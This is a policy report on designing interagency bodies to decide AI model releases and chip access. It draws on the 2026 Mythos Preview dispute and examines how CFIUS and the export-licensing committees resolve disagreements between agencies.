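# Designing interagency bodies that decide on AI risk when agencies have conflicting missions

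## Why agencies disagree about AI risk, and what an interagency body decides

An interagency body is a standing group of government agencies that makes or recommends decisions no single agency has the authority to make alone. One example is the Committee on National Security Systems, which dates from 1990 and deals with the computer systems behind US intelligence and military command, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). For decades the United States has used such bodies to decide whether a foreign company may buy an American one, and whether an American firm may sell sensitive technology abroad. Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence (AI): whether a company may release a powerful model, and who may obtain the chips and computing power to build one. The agencies involved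 have different missions and often want different answers.

Several agencies disagreed over Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic declined to release it to the public and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could look for holes in their own systems. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, was using the model, although its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect banks and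 power plants, had received a briefing but no access.

Each agency had an understandable reason to want something different. An intelligence agency can use an unknown flaw to get into a foreign network, but only until somebody repairs it. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims* relayed an account of this kind of use. A network-defence agency wants to find the same flaw and have it patched everywhere, which makes it useless to the intelligence agency. A trade department has to consider whether American firms can sell the model and what they lose if they cannot, while a finance ministry worries first about the banks.

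Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations to the list. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that capacity was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June and still had no clear guidance from the White House, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

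Agencies in a dispute like this disagree partly about facts, such as how well the model writes attacks or how much computing power it takes to serve, and sharing evidence can settle that part. They also disagree about how to weigh the model's benefits against its risks. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security or, in the wrong hands, harm it. Two agencies can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefit or the risk matters more. More evidence will not resolve that disagreement, so they need a rule for deciding.

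### The basic terms

An agency's mission is the task Congress or the President has given it. The mission shapes whom the agency hires, what data it collects and which failures its leaders have to explain.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines a frontier model as an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) instead defines frontier models by their potential danger, as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". The definition an interagency body uses affects which models it oversees. A relative test includes the leading model even if it is harmless and drops an older one that is still dangerous. A danger test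 avoids both mistakes but requires someone to measure the danger first.

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the category of "covered frontier model" based on how dangerous a model is. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Under that wording, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

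Compute is the computing power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models. Compute access is the ability to use advanced AI chips, either by buying them or by renting them from a cloud provider. Most developers rent because the hardware is too expensive to build and maintain. Egan and Heim estimate that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023.

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or in some cases before sharing them with a foreigner inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system.

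In September 2026 Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. Most of the record uses the older names.

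### Release decisions and compute-access decisions

A release decision determines whether a developer may release a model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Much of the practical argument is about timing, access and safeguards. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a limited preview for a small group.

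If officials wrongly allow a release, the developer gains customers and revenue. The harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a rural hospital whose computers stop working. If officials wrongly hold a model back, the developer loses sales and competitors gain. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on release could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Defenders also lose, since their software keeps flaws that the model would have found. Organisations that already have access benefit, as does an intelligence agency that can use the model while others cannot. The uneven losses matter politically because a developer knows exactly what a delay costs and will complain about it, while the hospital learns that it has a stake only after an attack.

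A compute-access decision determines who may buy advanced chips or rent time on them. If officials wrongly approve a sale, the chip maker or cloud provider is paid, but soldiers may face a better-equipped enemy, or the chips may help a foreign government repress people. Egan and Heim give military use and human rights abuses as the reasons for the US controls on AI chips. If officials wrongly refuse a sale, the American seller loses the order, and nobody is safer if the buyer can get an equivalent product from another country.

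Whether the customer buys chips or rents computing power also affects how serious a mistake is. A government cannot take back a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large system. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and can see how much computing power each customer uses. For this reason, Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which US law did not yet restrict when they wrote. They preferred requiring providers to verify their customers and report the risky ones. This approach depends on providers detecting front companies and split accounts, and Egan and Heim treated evasion as a risk.

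Decisions about model releases and compute access need different evidence. A release decision depends mainly on what the model can do, which agencies learn from tests, many of them run by the developer. A compute access decision depends mainly on who the customer is and what that customer intends, which agencies learn from intelligence reports and business records. The State Department may know a lot about a shipment of chips to the Persian Gulf but very little about whether a model can break into a power grid. An agency that deserves a vote on one decision therefore does not automatically deserve a vote on the other.

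### What each agency knows, and how it tends to err

Mi-Yong Kim chaired the Operating Committee, the first level at which agencies settle disputes over export licences, from 2015 to June 2021. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee*, Kim explained what Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each look for in a case. The last column of the table below is an inference from each agency's mission.

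| Agency | Mission | What it knows best | Error it is most inclined to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Promote US industry and trade; license exports; test AI models | Markets, foreign substitutes, the cost of a refusal | Approving a risky deal because a foreign rival would otherwise win it |
| Defense | Deter and fight wars | How a technology would strengthen a foreign military | Refusing because of a remote military use |
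| State | Conduct foreign relations | Other governments' aims and likely reactions | Granting access as a diplomatic favour |
| Energy | Maintain nuclear weapons and limit their spread | Nuclear uses of a technology | Looking hard at nuclear danger and past other kinds |
| Treasury | Manage public finance; protect the financial system | Investment, ownership, banks' exposure | Putting investment or the banks ahead of less visible risks |
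| Homeland Security (through CISA) | Protect civilian networks and infrastructure | Weak points of utilities, hospitals and local government | Sharing a dangerous tool so widely that it leaks |
| NSA | Collect foreign signals intelligence; protect national security systems | Adversaries' capabilities; how attackers use flaws | Keeping a model or a flaw secret while others stay exposed |

Kim would object to the first row. In the article for Bass, Berry & Sims, Kim insists that Commerce's role is not to advocate for industry at the expense of security, and that it votes to deny a licence whenever the harm is clear, whatever the economic cost. Kim was defending a process Kim had run against an amendment in Congress that would have changed it, but the figures give the claim some support. Traditionally, only about 1% of licence applications went to the Operating Committee, and 5% to 10% of its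 decisions went on to the political level above, or between 5 and 10 in every 10,000 applications. Rates this low suggest that agencies with different missions agree on most routine cases, though they can also mean that agencies give up on fights they expect to lose.

Few AI cases are routine, though. Kim found that disputes clustered where the rules were new or vague, as after the government restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020. When a technology has no obvious military use, agencies define "national security" differently, according to their missions and, to some extent, the political climate. Most decisions about frontier models are of this kind, so an AI body should expect a much larger share of contested cases than the licensing committees have had.

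The agencies also differ greatly in strength. By April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. The NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and a top official there wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If nobody designs the process, the agency with the most staff and the earliest access will tend to prevail, and the government will make the kind of error that agency is prone to.

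### The choices in designing a body

The first choice is who sits on the body and who chairs it. Intelligence officials may attend meetings of the export-licensing committees but do not vote. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator decides which models count as covered, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out. The Commerce secretary has a consulting role. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted that the final text, unlike the earlier draft, said the secretary would work through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

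The body also needs a voting rule. Under a consensus rule, any member can veto a decision by objecting. Under a majority rule, a decision needs the support of more than half of the voting members. Under a chair-decides rule, the members advise, the chair decides, and a member who disagrees may appeal. Appeals lead to escalation, which means moving a disputed case up to more senior officials and finally to the President. Escalation needs deadlines and a default outcome that determines whether the model is released or withheld if the body has not decided by the last day.

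Members of an interagency body can't use their votes well if they lack the facts. Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant things that the others don't. CISA was at this disadvantage in April 2026, when it had a briefing on Mythos and the NSA had the model itself. The body's designer has to decide what every member gets to see, and when.

Capture occurs when a body's decisions steadily shift away from its legal purpose and toward the interest of a firm, one agency or a political office. The pressure can come from within government as well as from industry. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at Commerce's testing unit were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence. The final choice is how much outsiders, such as courts and Congress, can check. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary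 framework for frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, so a company or a legislator cannot compare a decision with the standard behind it.

### How close the precedents are

Two American systems have long dealt with these choices. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The export-licensing committees settle disputes about what American firms may sell abroad. Both rely on evidence that the government will not show to the company. In licensing, according to Kim, the applicant learns the outcome but not which agency objected or why. Both handle deals that can be worth billions of dollars, and both judge case by case, because the same product can be harmless with one buyer and dangerous with another. An AI body would work under the same conditions.

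The comparison with machine tools is weaker over time, because a machine tool stays the same after it is licensed, while developers adjust AI models and their safeguards from week to week. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, by June. An approval tied to one version soon applies to a product that nobody uses, but no committee could keep up with reviewing every change.

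Releases also differ in whether the developer can recall them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and no order can recall the copies. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can switch the model off. The same difference exists between exporting chips and renting out computing power. An interagency body could reasonably demand much more certainty before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access to a hosted model.

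Neither system requires developers to submit a new model for review before releasing it at home. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

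The most serious difference is that the risk may come from a domestic firm. CFIUS needs a foreign investor, and an export licence needs an export or a foreign recipient. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls anyway, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Commerce gave permission to reactivate them around 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that Congress never explicitly authorised this kind of control over releases, though it allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another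 administration might have done the same. Export controls, which were designed for foreign buyers, had led to a shutdown for American customers too. They would fit even less well if the danger were a model that malfunctioned in American hands, with no foreign party involved.

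## How the Committee on Foreign Investment reaches a decision

Suppose a company in Singapore agrees to buy a California firm that designs networking chips for data centres. The firm also sells to the Defense Department, and the buyer earns part of its revenue in China. Commerce might welcome the investment, while Defense might worry about its supply of chips and who will see the designs. CFIUS has to reconcile these views and either clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or send it to the President. Only the President can prohibit a deal, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Reform* (2008).

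The committee has nine voting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). They are the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy departments, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor secretary are nonvoting members. Five White House offices, including the National Security Council, may observe. The Agriculture secretary joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural businesses.

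### The timetable

The two companies first decide whether to file. Filing is required for some deals, including certain purchases of firms whose technology is subject to export controls. Most companies file voluntarily, because once CFIUS clears a deal, the government will not reopen it unless, for example, the companies misled the committee or broke an agreement with it. A deal that nobody files stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the buyer to sell long after the purchase. CFIUS looks for such deals, and reported that in 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, opened inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings.

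Companies can file a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS must answer a declaration within 30 days. In 2025 the committee cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. A chip designer with a military customer would probably start with a notice. The 45-day review begins only when the Treasury, as chair, accepts the notice.

The Treasury also names one or more lead agencies. In this case, Defense would be the obvious choice to work alongside the Treasury. The lead agency negotiates any conditions with the companies. Other members may make their own inquiries, but the White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008) allows them to communicate with the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. This makes it harder for a company to play one agency off against another.

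Within 30 days of acceptance, the Director of National Intelligence gives the committee an analysis of the threat. The governing statute, *Title 50, § 4565* of the U.S. Code (2018), requires the director to include the views of all relevant intelligence agencies and identify gaps in what they know. The director has no policy role. If the deal would disrupt the intelligence agencies' own work, perhaps because one of them relies on the California firm, the director may describe the problem in a separate assessment. In principle, members can then read the threat analysis without wondering how far it reflects the agencies' own interests. The NSA, by contrast, designates covered AI models and also has a use for them.

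By day 45 the committee either clears the deal or opens an investigation. It must investigate if it finds an unresolved threat to national security. It must also investigate if a foreign government controls the buyer, unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine, at the level of deputy secretary or above, that the deal would not harm national security. Under the executive order, a single member, such as Defense, can also force an investigation by advising the chair that it sees an unresolved threat, even if the other eight members are satisfied with the deal.

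The investigation lasts up to another 45 days. In "extraordinary circumstances" the chair can extend it once, by 15 days, if the head or deputy head of the lead agency asks in writing. The regulation, U.S. Treasury's *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President*, limits the extension to outside events beyond anyone's control and to cases where protecting national security requires the extra time. If the case then goes to the President, the President has 15 days to announce a decision. The whole process can therefore take up to 120 days from acceptance, four times the maximum period of early access under Executive Order 14409.

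The process can also take longer because its deadlines are paused when Congress fails to fund the government. The autumn 2025 shutdown paused them for six weeks. Because the committee's members share the same deadlines, a funding lapse at one member can pause the process for all of them, as happened from 14 February to 30 April 2026, when only parts of Homeland Security were affected.

A clearance also requires the chair and the lead agency to both certify to Congress that no national security concerns remain unresolved. If the committee clears the deal after the 45-day review, each can delegate the signature to a Senate-confirmed official. After an investigation, nobody below deputy secretary or the equivalent may sign. A career official can do most of the work on the Singapore deal, but a senior political appointee is accountable for the result.

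### Risk analysis and conditions

CFIUS must analyze the risk in writing before it can suspend a deal, impose conditions on it or refer it to the President. The analysis covers threat, vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines threat as the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm, and consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability.

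In the Singapore deal, the threat depends on the buyer's owners and on how much pressure Beijing could put on its Chinese sales. The vulnerability lies in the chip designs and in the Pentagon's reliance on the firm. The consequence could be a Chinese copy of the chip, or a shortage of spare parts during a war. A hostile buyer may pose little risk if the target makes clothes, and a friendly buyer may need watching if the target makes missile parts. The published framework attaches no scores or weights to the three parts, so agencies can't use it to settle whether a risk is acceptable, but they can use it to see where they disagree. Defense has to explain whether it distrusts the buyer or can't replace the supplier, which are problems with different remedies.

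CFIUS often addresses a risk through a mitigation agreement, which sets conditions under which the deal may proceed. CFIUS staff have published a matrix of eight kinds of risk, including technology transfer, cybersecurity and assurance of supply, with sample conditions. The government might require the chip firm to store the designs on separate computers in the United States, have a government-approved security officer oversee access to them, and continue supplying the Pentagon for a fixed number of years.

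A divided committee can clear a deal with conditions instead of clearing it outright or opposing it. Commerce can then get the investment and Defense its chips without the two agreeing on whether foreign ownership is good or bad. In 2025, conditions were more common than abandoned or prohibited deals. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, while companies abandoned seven deals because they could not satisfy the committee or would not accept its terms. The President prohibited two more.

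Under the statute, any conditions agencies attach to a deal must resolve the security concern, and the committee has to consider whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and enforce them. Under the executive order, an agency that wants conditions must first give the committee a written statement of the risk and the measures reasonably necessary to address it. Negotiations start only if the committee approves. An agency may not use its place on the committee as leverage in another dispute with the company.

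Even so, the third option can become too easy. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, argue that officials increasingly impose conditions that do little for security, because they fear political criticism for approving anything with a link to China but are reluctant to block foreign investment. Heifetz is a lawyer who represents companies before CFIUS, and the paper draws mainly on other such lawyers, who have an interest in lighter conditions. Still, Heifetz and Grotto report that many government officials acknowledge the problem. They propose that deputy secretaries certify in writing that each set of conditions is necessary and narrowly tailored, and that agreements lapse after five years unless the deputies renew them.

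Each agreement also adds monitoring work that continues long after the decision. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements and conditions. Outside monitors and auditors do much of the checking, and the company they watch often pays them. Heifetz and Grotto point out that a company usually needs CFIUS's approval to hire a new auditor, which makes it hard to fire one who finds trivial faults and expands the work. An AI committee that attached conditions to releases would take on similar monitoring work.

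### What consensus means in law and in practice

No statute sets a voting threshold for CFIUS decisions, but people familiar with the committee describe it as a consensus body. This practice is based on several layers of rules.

| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Seven departments are voting members; National Intelligence and Labor are non-voting | Statute |
| The Trade Representative and the science office are also members | Executive order |
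| A member with an unresolved concern must recommend suspension, referral to the President or conditions | Statute |
| If members fail to reach consensus, supporters of an alternative must justify it in writing | Statute |
| One member can force an investigation | Executive order |
| Inability to decide sends the case to the President | Executive order and regulation |
| The chair reports the differing views to the President | Regulation |
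| Members keep negotiating until nobody objects to clearance | Practice |

The certification to Congress largely explains the practice in the last row. Two senior officials have to state that, in the committee's view, no security concerns remain, which is difficult while Defense is still objecting in writing. CFIUS reports that it does not conclude action on a deal with unresolved concerns. One member can therefore hold up a clearance, but it can't prohibit the deal. If it keeps objecting, the decision passes to the President, who may overrule it, so its veto is weaker than it would be under a pure consensus rule.

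The committee refers a case to the President when it recommends suspending or prohibiting the deal, when it cannot decide whether to recommend that, or when it asks the President to decide for some other reason. It can do so at any point in the review or investigation. The President may block the deal only after finding that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might harm national security and that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat.

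An older version of the U.S. Treasury's regulation referred to a committee unable to reach a "unanimous recommendation", while the current version refers to a "single recommendation". On paper, this allows the committee to send the President a recommendation that one member opposes. The rules also leave open who decides that the committee is deadlocked. The Treasury probably has considerable influence over that decision because it chairs the committee, and the chair writes the report on the members' differing views.

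Requiring agencies to write down their dissents seems valuable under any voting rule. If Defense wants to block the Singapore deal and Commerce wants conditions, each has to set out its case, where appropriate with its own analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The President then gets two arguments about the same facts rather than a compromise text that hides the dispute.

Consensus also depends on what the members want, which has changed. Heifetz and Grotto write that the Treasury, Commerce, State and the Trade Representative used to argue often for approving deals, in line with a long-standing policy of openness to foreign investment. They report that practitioners and current and former officials think this policy now carries less weight. Officials have more reason to ask searching questions about remote risks, because asking shows vigilance and has little downside for the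 agency. Under a consensus rule, every member's questions need an answer, so a committee of cautious members will be slow even when none of them wants to block the deal.

### Withdrawal and refiling

The annual figures show how slow. Each notice counts separately, so a deal that companies file twice appears twice.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 128 | 116 | 114 |
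| Notices withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Share of notices withdrawn and refiled | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Presidential decisions, by year the review began | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The shares in the fourth row come from Clifford Chance (2026). CFIUS also adopted conditions for 25 of the notices from 2025, including temporary conditions and ones that governed how companies abandoned a deal. Over the ten years from 2016, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents decided only nine cases. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions in the committee's history. They include President Biden's order against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, an order President Trump reversed. The latest two are Trump's orders against the Chinese-owned buyers of the audiovisual equipment maker Jupiter Systems, in 2025, and the chip company EMCORE, in 2026.

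The committee rarely needs the President to decide a case, partly because companies can withdraw their notice and file it again when time is short. Suppose the Singapore deal has reached day 85. Defense wants a ten-year guarantee of supply, Commerce thinks five years is enough, and the companies have only just seen a draft. The committee could ask for the 15-day extension, if the circumstances count as extraordinary, or refer the case to the President. Instead, the companies usually ask to refile, and the committee agrees, which allows up to 90 more days before the next deadline.

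Companies refiled 51 of the 61 notices they withdrew in the 2025 group, compared with 42 of 49 the year before, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Releases 2024 CFIUS Annual Report*. The committee used the official extension for only eight notices in 2025. The extension adds 15 days, which is evidently too little for most of the cases that run late, or too hard to justify. In theory, companies could refuse to withdraw and insist on an answer, but most would rather wait than risk a referral to the President with a recommendation to prohibit the deal.

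CFIUS and the lawyers explain the refilings differently. According to the committee, most withdrawals came after it had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Heifetz and Grotto largely blame duplicative questions from officials. Both explanations could be right. CFIUS does not publish how often disagreements among the agencies held up a decision, and neither account establishes it. Companies may also refile because the terms of the deal have changed.

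Difficult cases appear to be the ones that get refiled. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. But when CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most, so Chinese deals were apparently refiled more often than most. Investigations also tend to use all the time allowed. Half of the cases that closed in investigation took 91 days or more, at or just past the 90-day limit (which moves to the next business day if it falls on a weekend).

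The deadlines do seem to push the agencies to finish, but they can't make nine members agree. When the members need longer, the companies refile, which restarts the process. This has some value because it keeps disputes from reaching the President and allows time to negotiate a settlement, but the applicant bears most of the burden. An AI developer with a model ready to launch may not be able to wait another three months, even if an investor could. An AI committee that copied the CFIUS deadlines without considering what happens when members miss them would probably end up with refilings too.

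### The changes of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 tried to make the committee's reviews faster for some investors and tougher for others. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes the policy as calling for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment while encouraging investment from allied countries by investors who keep their distance from American adversaries. The policy also directed agencies to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. It favored concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date over permanent compliance duties.

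The effect on the committee's work is hard to see so far. In 2025 CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions and adopted 18 mitigation agreements, so the total in force may have begun to fall. But its examples of that year's conditions still include annual reports, independent audits and government approval of visits by foreigners, most of which have no natural end. The U.S. Steel agreement gives the government a veto over important corporate decisions.

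The time limit on mitigation also makes it harder for the committee to reach consensus, because some risks last as long as the foreign ownership does. If Defense fears that the Singapore buyer will one day pass on chip designs, no one-off task by the company can remove that risk. Without a continuing agreement, which would be the easiest compromise, Defense has to accept the risk or oppose the deal. Time limits make more sense for conditions that a company can complete and an inspector can check, such as a move to separate computer systems.

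The Known Investor Program is meant to reduce the time spent vetting the buyer. Treasury launched a pilot in 2025 to collect detailed information from foreign investors before they have a specific deal to file, and in February 2026 it asked for public comment on a permanent version. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, applicants would need a record of past filings, a clean compliance history and limited ties to adversary countries. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the programme would require far more information than an ordinary filing and would mainly benefit frequent filers from low-risk countries. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described it as a proposal.

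Advance vetting can cover only part of the risk analysis. Officials can study the Singapore company's owners and Chinese business before it bids for anything, and the intelligence director can already reuse a threat analysis of the same investor from the past 12 months. But officials can't judge vulnerability or consequence until they know what the company wants to buy. Heifetz and Grotto suggest approving a known investor's deals automatically after 30 days, unless a senior official such as a deputy secretary finds the American business too sensitive. This would reverse the usual burden, because an agency that wanted more time would have to persuade one of its most senior officials to ask for it.

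## How disputes over export licences are decided

In export licensing, one official decides a disputed case, whereas CFIUS members usually negotiate until nobody objects. An agency that disagrees with the official's decision has a few days to appeal. The procedure dates from President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*. The current version is in section 750.4 of BIS's export regulations (*Part 750*).

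Suppose an American chip maker wants to sell 2,000 advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre's Malaysian owner plans to rent most of the computing power to a company based in Shanghai. Since November 2026, the sale has needed a licence because of both the country and the tenant. Commerce might expect a foreign competitor to fill the order if the licence is refused. Defense might suspect that the tenant works for the Chinese military, and State might not want to offend Malaysia. Energy would look for any link to nuclear weapons.

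### From the application to the President

BIS has nine days after registering the application to check it. BIS can ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other agencies. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types. All three would probably want to see this one.

Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If an agency misses the deadline, or objects without giving reasons and a legal basis, BIS treats it as having no objection to Commerce's decision. Commerce then makes the decision, and can still deny the licence. An understaffed agency can lose its influence this way even if no one decided to exclude it.

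During the 30 days, reviewers can consult specialist interagency groups. The regulation names four, all chaired by State, which deal with missiles, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. None specialises in AI chips, so the agencies reviewing the Malaysian sale have no comparable group in which to settle technical questions before they take positions.

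If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee and then, on appeal, up through two more committees to the President.

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 | |
| Agencies make recommendations | 30 | 39 | Silence counts as no objection |
| Operating Committee | 14 | 53 | The chair decides |
| Appeal to ACEP | 5 | 58 | A Senate-confirmed official must sign |
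| ACEP | 11 | 69 | Majority; on a tie, the Operating Committee chair's decision governs |
| Appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 | The head of the agency must sign |
| Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 | Majority |
| Appeal to the President | 5 | 90 | The head of the agency must sign |
| President | No limit | | The President decides |

The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. The President has no deadline for deciding a referred application, unlike in a CFIUS case.

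The Commerce Department chairs all three committees. The commerce secretary appoints the Operating Committee's chair, an assistant secretary of commerce chairs ACEP, and the secretary chairs the Review Board. The board's other voting members are the secretaries of state, defense and energy. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies attend at each level but have no vote.

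Each further appeal needs a more senior official's signature. Defense can hold up a CFIUS clearance by maintaining its objection, but in licensing it has to act quickly. If the Operating Committee's chair approves the Malaysian sale, a Senate-confirmed official at Defense has five days to appeal in writing and cite the legal grounds. If ACEP also approves it, the defense secretary has five days to write to the commerce secretary. If nobody appeals in time, the last decision is final. The need for senior signatures probably helps to explain why so few cases reach the higher levels, since staff who need the secretary to sign a letter about 2,000 chips will first ask whether the case is worth it.

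According to Mi-Yong Kim's account for Bass, Berry & Sims, a tied vote at ACEP leaves the chair's decision in place. The 1995 order gave ACEP five voting members, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, no longer exists, so the remaining four can split two against two. If the chair has approved the Malaysian sale and Commerce supports it, Defense needs both State and Energy to overturn the approval. If the chair has refused it, supporters of the sale need three votes. The chair's decision therefore still carries weight after the case has moved to political appointees. Neither the 1995 order nor the current regulation provides for a tie at the Review Board.

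A case can also take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the foreign buyer, while State seeks assurances from the buyer's government, and whenever BIS and the applicant agree to a delay. BIS can also tell the applicant by letter that it intends to deny the licence, then suspend the clock while the two sides negotiate changes. Like refiling in CFIUS, this pause leaves time for a settlement and makes the official deadline a less reliable guide to how long a case will take.

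BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days in calendar 2025, up from 60 the year before. The 2025 figure covers about 30,500 applications and a 43-day government shutdown. The agencies' recommendations are due by day 39, so the average suggests that many applications take a long time even without a formal dispute. Checks on buyers before licensing can't explain much of this, because BIS carried out only 54 in fiscal 2025.

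Neither the order nor the regulation grants a licence automatically when the government misses a deadline. The chip maker can't ship until it gets an answer, so an agency that opposes a sale may benefit from delay even if it would lose the vote.

### Why a civil servant decides

The executive order does not explain why the Operating Committee's chair decides alone. Kim, a former chair, suggested that the arrangement was meant to keep politics out of the decision, since the officials who meet at this level are civil servants whose job is to apply existing regulations and written policy to the facts. Kim compared the chair to a judge who rules on the facts and the law and sets personal views aside.

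Kim also thought the arrangement kept any single agency from dominating. The chair is a Commerce employee but is supposed to be independent, and a separate Commerce representative on the committee makes the department's recommendation. In the Malaysian case, Defense would have to show that its concern about the tenant met the regulatory standard for a denial. The applicant could present information in person at an open session. If Defense thought the standard was too lenient, Kim would want it to get the regulation changed rather than seek an exception in one case.

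According to Kim, ACEP takes cases in which the rules are unclear or reasonable people disagree about them, and its decisions are meant to guide the Operating Committee in later cases. Political appointees can then settle a policy question once, and civil servants can apply the answer whenever the question comes up again.

Unlike most judges, the Operating Committee's chair works for one of the parties to the dispute. Under the 1995 order, the commerce secretary appoints the chair, who need not be a civil servant. A judge also needs law to apply, and when the government restricted sales to Huawei, the rules did not make clear which licences to approve. Kim acknowledged that the policy was difficult to apply. Some of the resulting decisions set precedents, while the committees treated others as one-offs, and Kim found the outcomes of many of these cases very difficult to predict.

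Kim rejected the complaint that the committee routinely ignored Defense, writing that in recent years the vast majority of the chair's decisions had matched unanimous recommendations by the agencies. Since the committee only gets cases on which the agencies disagree, they presumably often come to agree once they meet and compare what they know. If so, the meeting may matter as much as the chair's power to decide. When the chair did go against Defense, Kim said, it was because the facts did not support Defense's recommendation or the rules did not allow a denial. Kim made many of those decisions, and outsiders can't check this explanation because the discussions are closed.

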